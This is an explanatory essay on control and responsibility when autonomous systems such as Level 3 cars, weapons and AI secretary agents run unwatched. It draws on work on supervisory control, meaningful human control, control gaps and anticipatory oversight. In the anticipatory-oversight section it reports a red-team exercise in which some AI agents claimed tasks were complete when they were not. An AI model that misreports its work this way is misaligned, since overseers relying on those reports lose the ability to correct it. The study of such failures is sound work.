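# Control and responsibility when autonomous systems operate without human oversight

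## What it means to be in control and to be responsible

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Such systems drive cars on motorways, trade shares and write software, often with nobody watching. When one causes harm, people ask who was in control and who must answer for what it did. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have worked on these questions, but they often mean different things by "control" and "responsibility".

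A woman in the driver's seat of a car might watch a film on its screen while an automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway. If the system meets roadworks it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, which is a request that she take over. Takeover times vary, but if she needs ten seconds to put her hands on the wheel and understand the road ahead, who controls the car during that time?

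Authorities approve these systems under UN Regulation No. 157. According to the copy hosted by MarkLines, the active system must perform the driving task instead of the driver and manage all situations, including failures. The driver can override it at any time. The film must stop as soon as the system issues the demand to take over, and if she does not respond properly, the system must be able to bring the car to a stop. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, describes the engaged system as "in primary control of the vehicle". The woman is still the car's fallback user, because the car is Level 3 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains that at Level 3 a human driver must be available to resume control when the system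 fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

### Autonomy and oversight

Autonomy is a matter of degree. Burton and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from advisory systems, which recommend an action that a person then carries out, to systems to which people delegate both the decision and its execution. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents, software built around an AI model that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale and defines each role. An operator directs everything the agent does, a collaborator plans and acts alongside it, and a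 consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer can only monitor the agent.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from both capability and agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. Developers can also build the same capable model, with the same tools, to work at any of the five levels. How much a system does unsupervised is therefore somebody's design decision, as when the makers of the motorway car decided that its driver could look away.

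The difference between approving and supervising an autonomous system matters a good deal once nobody is watching. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe it as a difference in causal role. When a person must approve each action, the process produces no output without her. When she supervises, the process runs by default and she can stop or redirect it. Baum and Laux point to two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. On one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; on the next, the human has a limited time to veto it. The steps look close together, but if the person falls asleep, the first system halts and the second carries on.

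People can also set limits on what a system may do before it starts. Baum and Laux illustrate all three arrangements with a single car. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so she acts as a gate. It picks its own route but lets her override the choice, so she acts as a switch. It brakes too fast in an emergency for anyone to step in, but she can shape its response in advance if the car lets her adjust how sensitive the braking is. They count setting limits in advance as control only if someone can later revise the limits in light of how the system behaves; otherwise it is ordinary design.

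Human oversight means that a person is in a position to watch a running system, understand it and change what it does, which takes more than a place in one of these arrangements. According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce risk substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it is a gate but does not oversee the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight never arises incidentally, and that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, understanding what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The woman with the film has causal power because the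 wheel and pedals work, but she lacks epistemic access and will still lack it for some seconds after the screen goes dark.

### What a supervisor does, and what lapses when nobody watches

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the work of supervising an automatic system into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) presents them as a cycle.

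- **Plan:** decide what the computer should control automatically and when to shut it down.
- **Teach:** program those plans into the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy call this step "instructing"; "teach (give commands)" is the wording of Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments while it continues.
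- **Intervene:** break into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
- **Learn:** draw from experience whatever helps with the next round of planning.

The cycle's feedback loops run at different speeds. Feedback within monitoring is almost immediate, feedback from interventions to new instructions takes longer, and feedback from learning to planning takes the longest.

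When nobody watches the system, the fast loop of monitoring and intervening is the first to stop. Monitoring stops by definition, and intervening usually stops with it, because a person who has not noticed a problem has no reason to intervene, however good her controls are. Planning and teaching took place before the run began, and their results stay in force as instructions, but nobody revises them to suit what is happening now. Learning can continue if the system keeps records and somebody reads them later, but this helps the next run, not the current one.

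When a driver stops monitoring, an alarm can restore part of what is lost. Sheridan's own paper has a six-item version of the list, in which discovering that the machine has failed or finished is a separate function. A transition demand, the alarm for the driver to take over, automates that function. A Level 3 car is designed to let the driver stop monitoring but still be able to intervene. However, a driver who intervenes normally relies on what she has just been monitoring, and an alarm alerts her to a problem without showing her the state of the road.

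Automation does not cover all failures equally. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in extreme cases, while people handle the follow-up and manage less threatening failures entirely. With nobody in the control room, such a plant would be better protected against a sudden catastrophe than against a modest fault.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

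Sheridan's list describes activities, but not whether a given person is able, permitted or expected to perform them. A scheme from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, distinguishes these matters. Frank Flemisch, one of its developers, continues the work in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), a chapter that connects all four of the scheme's notions with accountability.

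Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do, including whether the actor may change who is in control. Control is actually influencing the situation so that it goes, or stays, the way the controller prefers, normally through a loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. People assign responsibility beforehand to motivate the right conduct, and assess it afterwards to hold an actor to account. When the actor is a machine, the people and organisations behind it bear its share of responsibility.

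The scheme puts these in order. Take the portion of a task for which an actor bears responsibility. It should be no larger than the portion over which the actor has authority, and that in turn should be no larger than the portion the actor is able to handle:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A design is inconsistent when it breaks this order. In the extreme case, automation does the whole task while a human keeps all the responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same problem in AI oversight, where a poor design makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, and so creates an illusion of human control.

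For the motorway car, the four notions come out as follows.

| | Before the demand | During the ten seconds | After she takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The system can drive this stretch. She has the skill but is not looking. | The system can still steer, and can stop the car. Her ability grows as she takes in the road. | She can drive. |
| Authority | The system may drive; she may override it. | Unchanged. | She may drive, or hand the task back when conditions allow. |
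| Control | The system | The system, until she acts | She |
| Responsibility | The makers must see that the system drives safely; she must stay available. | The makers must see that it goes on driving safely and stops if she does not respond; she must respond. | She must drive safely. |

In the second or third second, the software controls the car in the sense of running the loop. The woman has full authority to seize the wheel but very little ability to use it well. We could consistently hold her responsible for responding to the demand, but not for the car's exact path at that moment. She does not yet have operational control, which is the power and readiness to change what the system is doing now. She has the power throughout, but she becomes ready later, some time before the tenth second. Meaningful human control is a separate standard, which requires that the system respond to the relevant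 human reasons and that its conduct trace back to a person who understands it.

The order can fail in a subtler way if her belief about who is driving differs from the software's record. For example, she might grip the wheel to steady herself while she looks for her glasses, and the software might register the grip as a takeover and disengage. She would then believe that the car is steering while the software's record shows her as the driver, and the car would be under less control than it needs.

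Designers sometimes knowingly accept an inconsistency. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles, engineers let drivers override the automation even in emergencies too fast for human reactions, because the law then required that drivers could always do so. Regulation 157 keeps this right of override. China is addressing the inconsistency by focusing on drivers' ability. From July 2027, a mandatory national standard will require every Level 3 system to judge in real time whether the driver is able to take over, according to 凤凰网's *L3强制国标来了，每次“脱手”将由厂商买单？* (2026), a Chinese motoring article. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, from the German trade publication Autohaus, reports that Mercedes and BMW are avoiding the problem by leaving Level 3 for now.

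### Who can be responsible, and in what sense

The table mentions both the driver and the makers, who relate to the car in different ways. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call a person who contributes directly to what a system does an operator. Its enablers are the designers, software engineers, manufacturers and regulators who create and maintain it. An organisation has both. A police officer is an operator of the police force, and the regulator who oversees the force is an enabler. In their usage, a fully autonomous machine decides and acts without human oversight or intervention, so it has enablers but no operators. The Level 3 car is not fully autonomous in this sense because it has an operator some of the time. During the ten seconds, the fallback user is becoming its operator.

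Responsibility can also be forward-looking or backward-looking. Someone with forward-looking responsibility has an obligation to do something. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that once the time to do it has passed, she is responsible in the backward-looking sense and becomes a candidate for praise or blame. When the chime sounds, the woman has an obligation to respond, and after the tenth second one can ask whether she met it. The manufacturer's obligations began much earlier, when its engineers decided how much warning the car would give.

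Backward-looking responsibility covers answerability, blameworthiness and liability, which are easily confused. A person is answerable if she owes others an explanation and a justification, blameworthy if she deserves blame, and liable if she owes compensation or faces a legal penalty. An engineer may be answerable for why the demand came only ten seconds before the roadworks, but if she has an excellent explanation, she is not to blame. Someone who did nothing wrong can still be liable. Burton and colleagues give the example of vicarious liability in English law, under which one party may have to compensate a victim for harm that another party negligently caused. They stress that moral and legal responsibility can each exist without the other, and that a criminal conviction requires much greater fault than an award of damages.

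Legal responsibility need not fall on whoever does most of the driving. Huang (2026) reports in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that China's draft law would make the carmaker liable while Level 3 functions are active. At Level 2, the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems (text on EUR-Lex) leaves responsibility with the driver because these systems do not completely take over the driving task. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, and TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the driver remains responsible at all times.

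Holding a Level 2 driver responsible looks inconsistent under the scheme if one counts only who steers. The defence is that she has a duty to keep watching, and by watching she keeps the ability that her responsibility requires. This defence depends on how well people can keep watching a machine that rarely requires them to act.

### When blame fits, and what defeats it

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set three conditions for blaming someone who has failed to meet an obligation. She must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. She must have had causal control, meaning that she performed the action or caused the consequence. And she must have known, or should have known, that what she did was wrong or would have unacceptable results. Philosophers largely agree that blame requires all three conditions, though they disagree about how to interpret each one. On the usual view,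 the car's software fails the first condition. It may count as a minimal agent, since it can decide and act on its own, but it cannot weigh moral considerations, so blaming it would be inappropriate.

Burton and colleagues use two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, but their control condition is stricter because the action must also reflect the person's intentions or desires. The difference matters most for enablers. Suppose a programmer's code misreads the roadworks and the car swerves. She helped to cause the swerve, so she meets the looser control condition, and whether she is to blame depends on what she should have foreseen. But she intended nothing that the swerve reflects, so under the stricter condition she may escape blame regardless of what she knew. Several disputes about autonomous systems depend on which meaning of control each side has in mind.

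Even when someone seems to meet the conditions, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks look for three kinds of defeater. A justification applies when a person breaks one obligation because another outweighs it, and so does nothing wrong. Their example is someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because his mother needs urgent care. An excuse leaves the act wrong but removes the blame because of something particular to the situation, such as dizziness, coercion or ignorance that was not the person's fault. An exemption applies to someone who lacks the capacity for moral control, as a young child does.

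Justification, excuse and exemption could all arise in the car. If the fallback user ignores the chime because her son is choking in the next seat, and she trusts the car to stop itself, she may well be justified. If the chime was broken and she never heard it, she has an excuse. If a six-year-old is in the driver's seat, he is exempt, and attention shifts to whoever put him there.

People who lack control when they cause harm are not always excused, because they may have had control earlier. Someone who causes harm while drunk lacks direct control at that moment, but he had indirect control when he was sober and could have stopped drinking. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that he can be indirectly to blame for that reason. The same applies to a fallback user who takes a sleeping pill before joining the motorway. She can't control her failure to respond in the ten seconds she has to take over,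 but she could have chosen not to take the pill. Enablers have only indirect control over what the car does on the road, but they have it for longer. For example, the engineer who decided how early the demand to take over would sound had months to consider that a driver might be absorbed in a film.

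## Does the absence of oversight mean that no one is in control?

While the woman in the motorway car watches her film, she is not steering, and nor is any other person. A short argument leads from this to the conclusion that no one is in control:

1. A person controls a system only while she has the power to intervene in what it is doing.
2. When nobody watches a system, nobody has that power.
3. So nobody controls a system that nobody watches.

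The second premise is false as it stands, because the wheel and pedals work throughout the film. The woman has the power to intervene, though she is not ready to use it. We can repair the argument by replacing power with operational control, which also requires readiness to intervene. The second premise is then close to true, because someone who is not watching is rarely ready to act until something alerts her. But the first premise becomes more demanding, since it now implies that a person controls a system only while she is ready to step in immediately.

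### Must a controller be able to step in?

*Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) describes two kinds of control distinguished by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Regulative control is the ability to act otherwise or to bring about a different outcome. Guidance control requires only that an action come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. In a standard kind of example, a learner driver turns left at a junction. Her instructor has his own set of controls and would have turned the car left if she had tried anything else. She therefore lacked regulative control over where the car went, but she had guidance control because she steered it left for her own reasons.

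The learner has control without the power to change the outcome, so the first premise does not hold for every kind of control. However, she is still steering, while nobody is steering an unwatched system. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand quote, offers a closer comparison in his account of what it takes to see to it that something happens. A person must satisfy herself that some process will bring the thing about, check from time to time that it is still working, and alter or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed.

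Suppose a gardener puts a thermostat on her greenhouse heater and checks the greenhouse every morning. At three in the morning she is asleep and could not respond to a fault. It would be odd to say that she loses control of the temperature when she falls asleep and regains it at breakfast. By Goodin's standard, she is seeing to it that her tomatoes survive, and she still meets that standard if a freak power cut kills them.

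But Goodin's standard still includes checking and altering, so the gardener needs the power to intervene at some point. How often she needs it depends on what can go wrong and how fast. If an hour of frost would kill the plants and the heater often fails, a check each morning is not enough. A more plausible first premise is therefore that control requires the power to intervene often enough for the risks involved. With that premise, it no longer follows that every unwatched system is out of control.

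### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, go further and describe a kind of control that does not require anyone to be close to the action in time or space. They were responding to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. A person's presence does not guarantee such control. Someone who only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little, despite being involved in every decision.

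Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza apply to the workings of a single mind, by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. Guidance control requires that this mechanism respond to reasons and that it be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions on the system and the people around it, which they call tracking and tracing.

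Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Imagine some tennis fans who see Federer win match point against Nadal and switch off the television, believing that he is this year's champion. Rain has interrupted the match and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, but Federer goes on to win this year's too. The fans' belief is true and well grounded, but they do not know that he won, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

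Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to behaviour. In a simplified form, let R be a reason that the relevant people have for the system to do A. The system tracks R if both of these are true:

- If R held, the system would do A.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do A.

Both statements are counterfactuals, so they also concern situations that may never arise. A good record is therefore not enough to establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An attentive person might notice such an error the first time, but without oversight the system could repeat it indefinitely.

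A system must track both the facts of its surroundings and people's moral reasons. A weapon, for instance, should detect any children near its target and hold its fire because of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, since machine learning deals in probabilities, but they say that we may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Tracking can also depend on who uses the system. They describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. A crew that knows about the error can read the gauge correctly, but if a new crew takes over without being told, the gauge stops tracking the fuel for its users, even though the gauge itself has not changed.

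The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands two things, or is in a position to understand them. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have. The second is that others may justifiably blame her, or react to her in other moral ways, because of what the system does and the role she occupies. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' affair, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but do not understand its limits. The weapon is not under meaningful human control, because no one person understands both things.

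Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditions to the question of whether a weapon may attack without a person's decision at the time. Some critics of autonomous weapons say that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, a writer on military law, replies that control is sufficient if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller may be far away and may have finished her work before the attack. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because requiring commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure that they do.

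They illustrate the difficulty with a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider first. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, the training of its operators, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the risk that the enemy will tamper with its software, and whether the general's staff could switch the weapon off immediately if they had to. The power to intervene, a condition of control in the original argument, is here something that a distant controller has to think about in advance.

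Meaningful human control does not make a system good. If a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and it does exactly what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count both of their conditions, tracking and tracing, as met. They present these only as necessary conditions. A system that fails either one is not under meaningful human control, but meeting both may not be enough.

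### Whose reasons does the system track?

A person's reasons for an action can be near to it or remote from it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes an example from later work on the theory, in which a car steers right. The nearest reason is the driver's intention to steer right. More remote reasons are her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to get home safely, and her wish to sleep well and so perform well at work the next day. Near reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action, while remote reasons include plans, values and commitments that cover many actions. A car can respond perfectly to near reasons, such as the need to slow down for a bend, but fail to respond to a remote one, such as the driver's preference for a safe journey over a fast one.

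When a child runs into the road, a driver who is watching forms an intention to brake, but a passenger absorbed in a film does not. This poses a problem if a system has to track people's intentions to be under human control, because an unwatched car would often have no immediate intention to track.

Veluwenkamp answers that the theory should not concern intentions at all. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that move a person, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. He argues that theories of responsibility need normative reasons. A drug addict with irresistible desires acts on motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count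 against taking the drug. Similarly, the child in the road is a normative reason to brake even if nobody in the car has noticed, and the car can track that reason.

The solution creates a problem of its own, because a fact may be a reason for everybody. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it, as when someone ought to visit a woman because she is his own mother. A reason is agent-neutral if it does not, as when he ought to visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

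1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Its defenders say that tracking plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
4. So the account conflicts with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral, such as classical utilitarianism.

The argument depends most on its third premise. If everyone has the same reasons, none belong specifically to the operator or the designer, so we cannot find out who controls a system by asking whose reasons it tracks. Veluwenkamp imagines a system that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, we cannot tell from its aim, however lofty, who is responsible.

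The difficulty also arises for many non-utilitarian theories, because they accept that some reasons are agent-neutral, and reasons of safety are good candidates. The child in the road gives the passenger, the engineer and the regulator the same reason to want the car to brake. When the car does brake, this shows that it responds to the right fact, but not that any one of these people controls it.

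Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would mean rejecting many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility they drew on. Or they could assign responsibility using tracing instead of tracking. He prefers the last option, which also seems best for unwatched systems. We would then use tracking to determine whether the system responds to the reasons it should, and tracing to determine who controls it.

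### Giving up control in order to gain it

If control can work at a distance, people may sometimes gain control by handing a task over. Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, calls this the control paradox. Van de Poel and Sand quote his 2021 statement of it: "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He argues that software controls many things better than people do, so people who care about control should let software handle them.

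The paradox is less strange once we ask what is being controlled. The woman in the car gives up control of the wheel, but if the automation drives better than she does, she gains control over whether she gets home safely, which is why she wanted control of the wheel. She stops attending to the near reasons so that the car can serve the remote ones better.

Her gain depends on whether the software is better at the task, which is a factual question about each system, and on whether she can take the task back. Di Nucci compares delegation to machines with delegation to politicians, according to a description of his book at The Living Library, an online digest. Voters give power to representatives to be governed better, but recent populist uprisings suggest that many feel disempowered and neglected. Voters can at least remove a representative at the next election, but someone who hands a task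 to a machine and then forgets how to do it, or cannot withdraw it, can only rely on the machine continuing to work well.

The paradox mainly describes the delegator's position, and other people may lose from the arrangement. A firm that automates its loan decisions may control its losses better than before, while an applicant who could once have argued with a clerk now has less influence over the result.

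In an earlier piece, *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci (2014) claims that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear robots. Di Nucci does not claim that all delegation is safe. What matters is where the theoretical and practical limits of sustainable delegation lie, and the piece describes these as difficult to define precisely.

### The control gap

One way to set such a limit is by the risk a system poses to others. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reject the idea of a responsibility gap and propose that of a control gap instead. In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an agent has a control gap if and only if the causal control it actually has is less than the moral control it ought to have or at least emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that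 lacks this ability may still emulate it by behaving as if it responded to such reasons.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain how much control an agent should have by comparing two drivers. A drunk driver poses a morally unacceptable risk to others because alcohol has impaired his ability to recognise reasons and react to them in time. A sober driver has an accident only because the sun was shining in her eyes, and she was neither negligent nor reckless. They say that her accident falls within the range of acceptable risk, however terrible its results. They generalise that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses a morally unacceptable risk to others.

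A control gap is therefore different from the absence of a supervisor. The drunk driver has a control gap even though he is at the wheel with his eyes on the road. An office lift that runs all night without an attendant has none if its engineers have built and maintained it well. A gap can exist for years before it causes an accident, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a gap latent.

The acceptable level of risk may vary with the kind of agent. Two critics objected that a machine would count as acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be stricter. We might forgive a driver for a flaw that is part of being human, but not forgive a machine for a comparable flaw that its makers could have removed.

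Their step from a blameless accident to an acceptable risk is open to question. Suppose a driver loses control of his car because he has a violent reaction to a medicine, of a kind no doctor has ever recorded. Nobody is to blame, but the other people on the road were in as much danger as if he had been drunk. Whether the risk was acceptable depends on whether we judge it by the facts or by what anyone could have known. The same is true of a car with a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers, which suggests that a flaw nobody could have discovered would not count as a control gap. If so, a system without a control gap may still be dangerous.

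Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to close control gaps, because these gaps expose others to unacceptable risk. They call it the duty of moral control. It is a second-order duty, meaning a duty to make sure that an agent can fulfil its other duties. When the agent is a machine, the duty falls on its enablers. Designers and manufacturers are responsible for how the machine works, and regulators for whether and where people may use it.

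Enablers can fulfil the duty in four ways. Two of them raise the machine's control, and two lower the amount of control it needs.

- They can turn the machine into a moral agent, which would then handle moral reasons for itself.
- They can provide meaningful human control, so that the machine and its operators together behave as a moral agent would.
- They can add safety barriers. Some barriers prevent harm, such as a fixed limit in a firm's software on the financial risks that employees can take. Others limit the damage afterwards, such as a backup generator.
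- They can change the conditions in which the machine operates, for example with a rule that drones must keep away from built-up areas.

These options are not equally useful when nobody is watching. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider few if any existing machines fully autonomous, and they credit machines with little moral control, if any. They describe meaningful human control largely as a way for operators to step in and correct a machine. This is narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's concept, and it does not help while the operators are absent. Control then depends mostly on barriers and on restrictions about where and when the machine may run.

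### Oversight before the system acts

Barriers and restrictions work well for a drone that must stay away from houses, but they are harder to define for an agent that handles a person's affairs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers a secretary agent, a program that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and refers some matters to her. It handles dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, the agent would save her little work. If she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she would miss much of what she cares about.

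Over a week, the agent declines a number of meetings. Each refusal has a good explanation: the slot was taken, the person was unfamiliar or the topic was peripheral. But most of the refusals go to her own students, who tend to ask at short notice, long after journalists and collaborators have made their arrangements. She considers supervising her students one of her main commitments and would reject this pattern if she saw it.

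This can happen without a single bad decision. Suppose that journalists and collaborators ask three weeks ahead, when nearly all her slots are free, and students ask two days ahead, when four in five are full. An agent that offers whatever is free will turn away about four in five student requests and hardly any others. Anyone who checked the refusals one at a time would approve them all, and the weekly total would look ordinary. To find the problem, she would have to sort the refusals by who had asked, which she would think to do only if she already had her students in mind.

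In the language of tracking, the agent responds to near reasons but misses a remote one. Baum and colleagues conclude that the agent must be given the remote reasons before it starts. A human secretary learns many of these reasons by working in the office, and her employer can ask whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on either of these with an AI agent, so its user must write down her commitments in what they call a normative agenda. The agenda has four kinds of content, and the last column shows how each might read in this case.

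| Content | What it specifies | For the research leader |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Protect her research time, but put supervision ahead of it. |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group. |
| Considerations | Values and commitments to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | Students often ask late, and she owes them her time. |
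| Escalation triggers | When the agent must ask her or hand a matter back | Ask before refusing the same student twice in a month. |

The user exercises this kind of oversight before the agent acts. It does not replace ordinary oversight, because she still has to step in when an escalation trigger is met. The agenda is never complete, so she revises it after each period of work, once she has inspected what the agent did. In Sheridan's terms, supervision shifts from monitoring to planning and teaching before the agent acts and learning afterwards.

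Inspection may also reveal priorities she never wrote down. She may realise how much it matters to her that students come first only when she sees a week of refusals. If she did not foresee the problem well enough to write a trigger for it, some students will already have gone without supervision, and the cycle can protect only those who ask later. Anticipatory oversight therefore suits harms that build up slowly and can be repaired. It is a poor safeguard against a single irreversible act, such as sending a confidential manuscript to a rival, unless an authorisation boundary already rules the act out.

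An agenda also has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list three kinds of mechanism: training that shapes how the agent responds to reasons, limits within its own decision process, and outside constraints such as restricted network access. They count an arrangement as anticipatory oversight only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes, which is the same as the tracking test. The user must also be able to express her reasons without reducing them to a flat list of rules, compare what the agent did with the agenda, and make revisions that take effect in time.

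Baum and colleagues think that current systems do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They cite an exercise in which researchers attacked working agents, and some agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed that they had not. A user who checked only such reports would revise her agenda based on false information. Baum and colleagues recommend delaying the deployment of high-risk systems that cannot meet the requirements.

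Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp's worry about whose reasons a system tracks. The research leader has a duty to supervise these particular students because she is their supervisor, and a journalist or a software engineer does not share that duty. When the agent tracks it, the agent tracks one of her reasons, even if the duty ultimately rests on considerations that apply to everyone. This answer works well for a personal assistant but less well for a driverless taxi that brakes for a child, because everyone has that reason to brake. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only systems that act for someone in a definite role, and they leave aside cases in which that someone is an institution, such as a taxi company.

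### Is this only an appearance of control?

An organisation could appear to be in control by producing an agenda, a log of inspections and a list of revisions, without controlling anything. A manager might copy an agenda from a template, sign the inspection record every Friday without reading the log, and still satisfy an auditor. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call the result oversight theatre.

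They reply that their requirements make such an illusion visible, but they do not claim that the requirements prevent it. It is possible to tell an agenda that sets out reasons from a checklist, and a user who reads a week's refusals for patterns from one who only files them. The user also remains answerable for the harm even if she completed the paperwork.

This reply is candid, but it leaves open who will see the illusion. The manager who signs without reading is the one responsible for inspecting, and he will not expose himself. Someone else, such as an auditor or one of the neglected students, would have to look, and would need access to the records. That person could run two fairly simple tests: change an item in the agenda to see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it, and ask when an inspection last led to a revision. If the agenda has stayed the same through a year of varied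 work, probably nobody has been reading the logs.

### The senses in which an unwatched system is controlled

The repaired argument is right about operational control. When nobody is both able and ready to steer a system, as in the motorway film, nobody has operational control of it. But someone may still have other kinds of control over it during that time, and the gap may be harmless. The table compares four systems while nobody is watching them. The last is a trading program that a bank employee wrote and left running when she moved to another firm. Her former colleagues have forgotten it.

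| | Does anyone have operational control? | Does the system meet tracking and tracing? | Is there a control gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at night | No | Yes, if its engineers understand it and it responds to faults and loads as it should | No, if they maintain it well |
| Motorway car during the film | No; the woman has the power but is not ready | Yes, if it responds to the road as it should and someone at the maker understands its limits and her own role | No, if the remaining risk is acceptable |
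| Secretary agent in its first week | No, except when it refers a matter to its user | It tracks full slots but not her commitment to her students | Probably, if the students' loss is serious |
| Forgotten trading program | No | Doubtful on both counts | Very likely |

The trading program is a hard case for tracing. Its author is part of its design history, understood what it could do, and knew that others might blame her for it, so the program meets the literal wording of the condition. But she no longer has access to the program, and nobody at the bank knows it exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to take active steps to prevent bad outcomes, and the program fails that standard. The gardener asleep at three in the morning cannot act either, but she will look at her heater at breakfast and can replace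 it if it has failed, whereas nobody will look at the trading program until it loses a noticeable amount of money.

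## Decision procedures in which no single party can settle the outcome

The bank could have assigned one or two people to watch its trading program. But people can share power over a system in a way that leaves none of them individually responsible when it causes harm. Researchers in logic and game theory have worked out when this happens by treating a decision as a procedure with fixed rules and asking, for each possible outcome, whether any one party could have prevented it.

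### A missile launch as a decision tree

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) begins with the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that neither can turn both.

A decision mechanism is a tree that represents such a procedure. It has four parts:

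- a set of agents;
- a starting point that branches into further decision points and finally into end points;
- for each decision point, the actions open to each agent and a rule that fixes which point comes next once they have acted;
- an outcome, Yes or No, at each end point.

The decision tree for a missile launch has two decision points, one for the President and one for the officers. It has three end points: the President does not authorise a launch, at least one officer does not turn a key, or the missiles launch.

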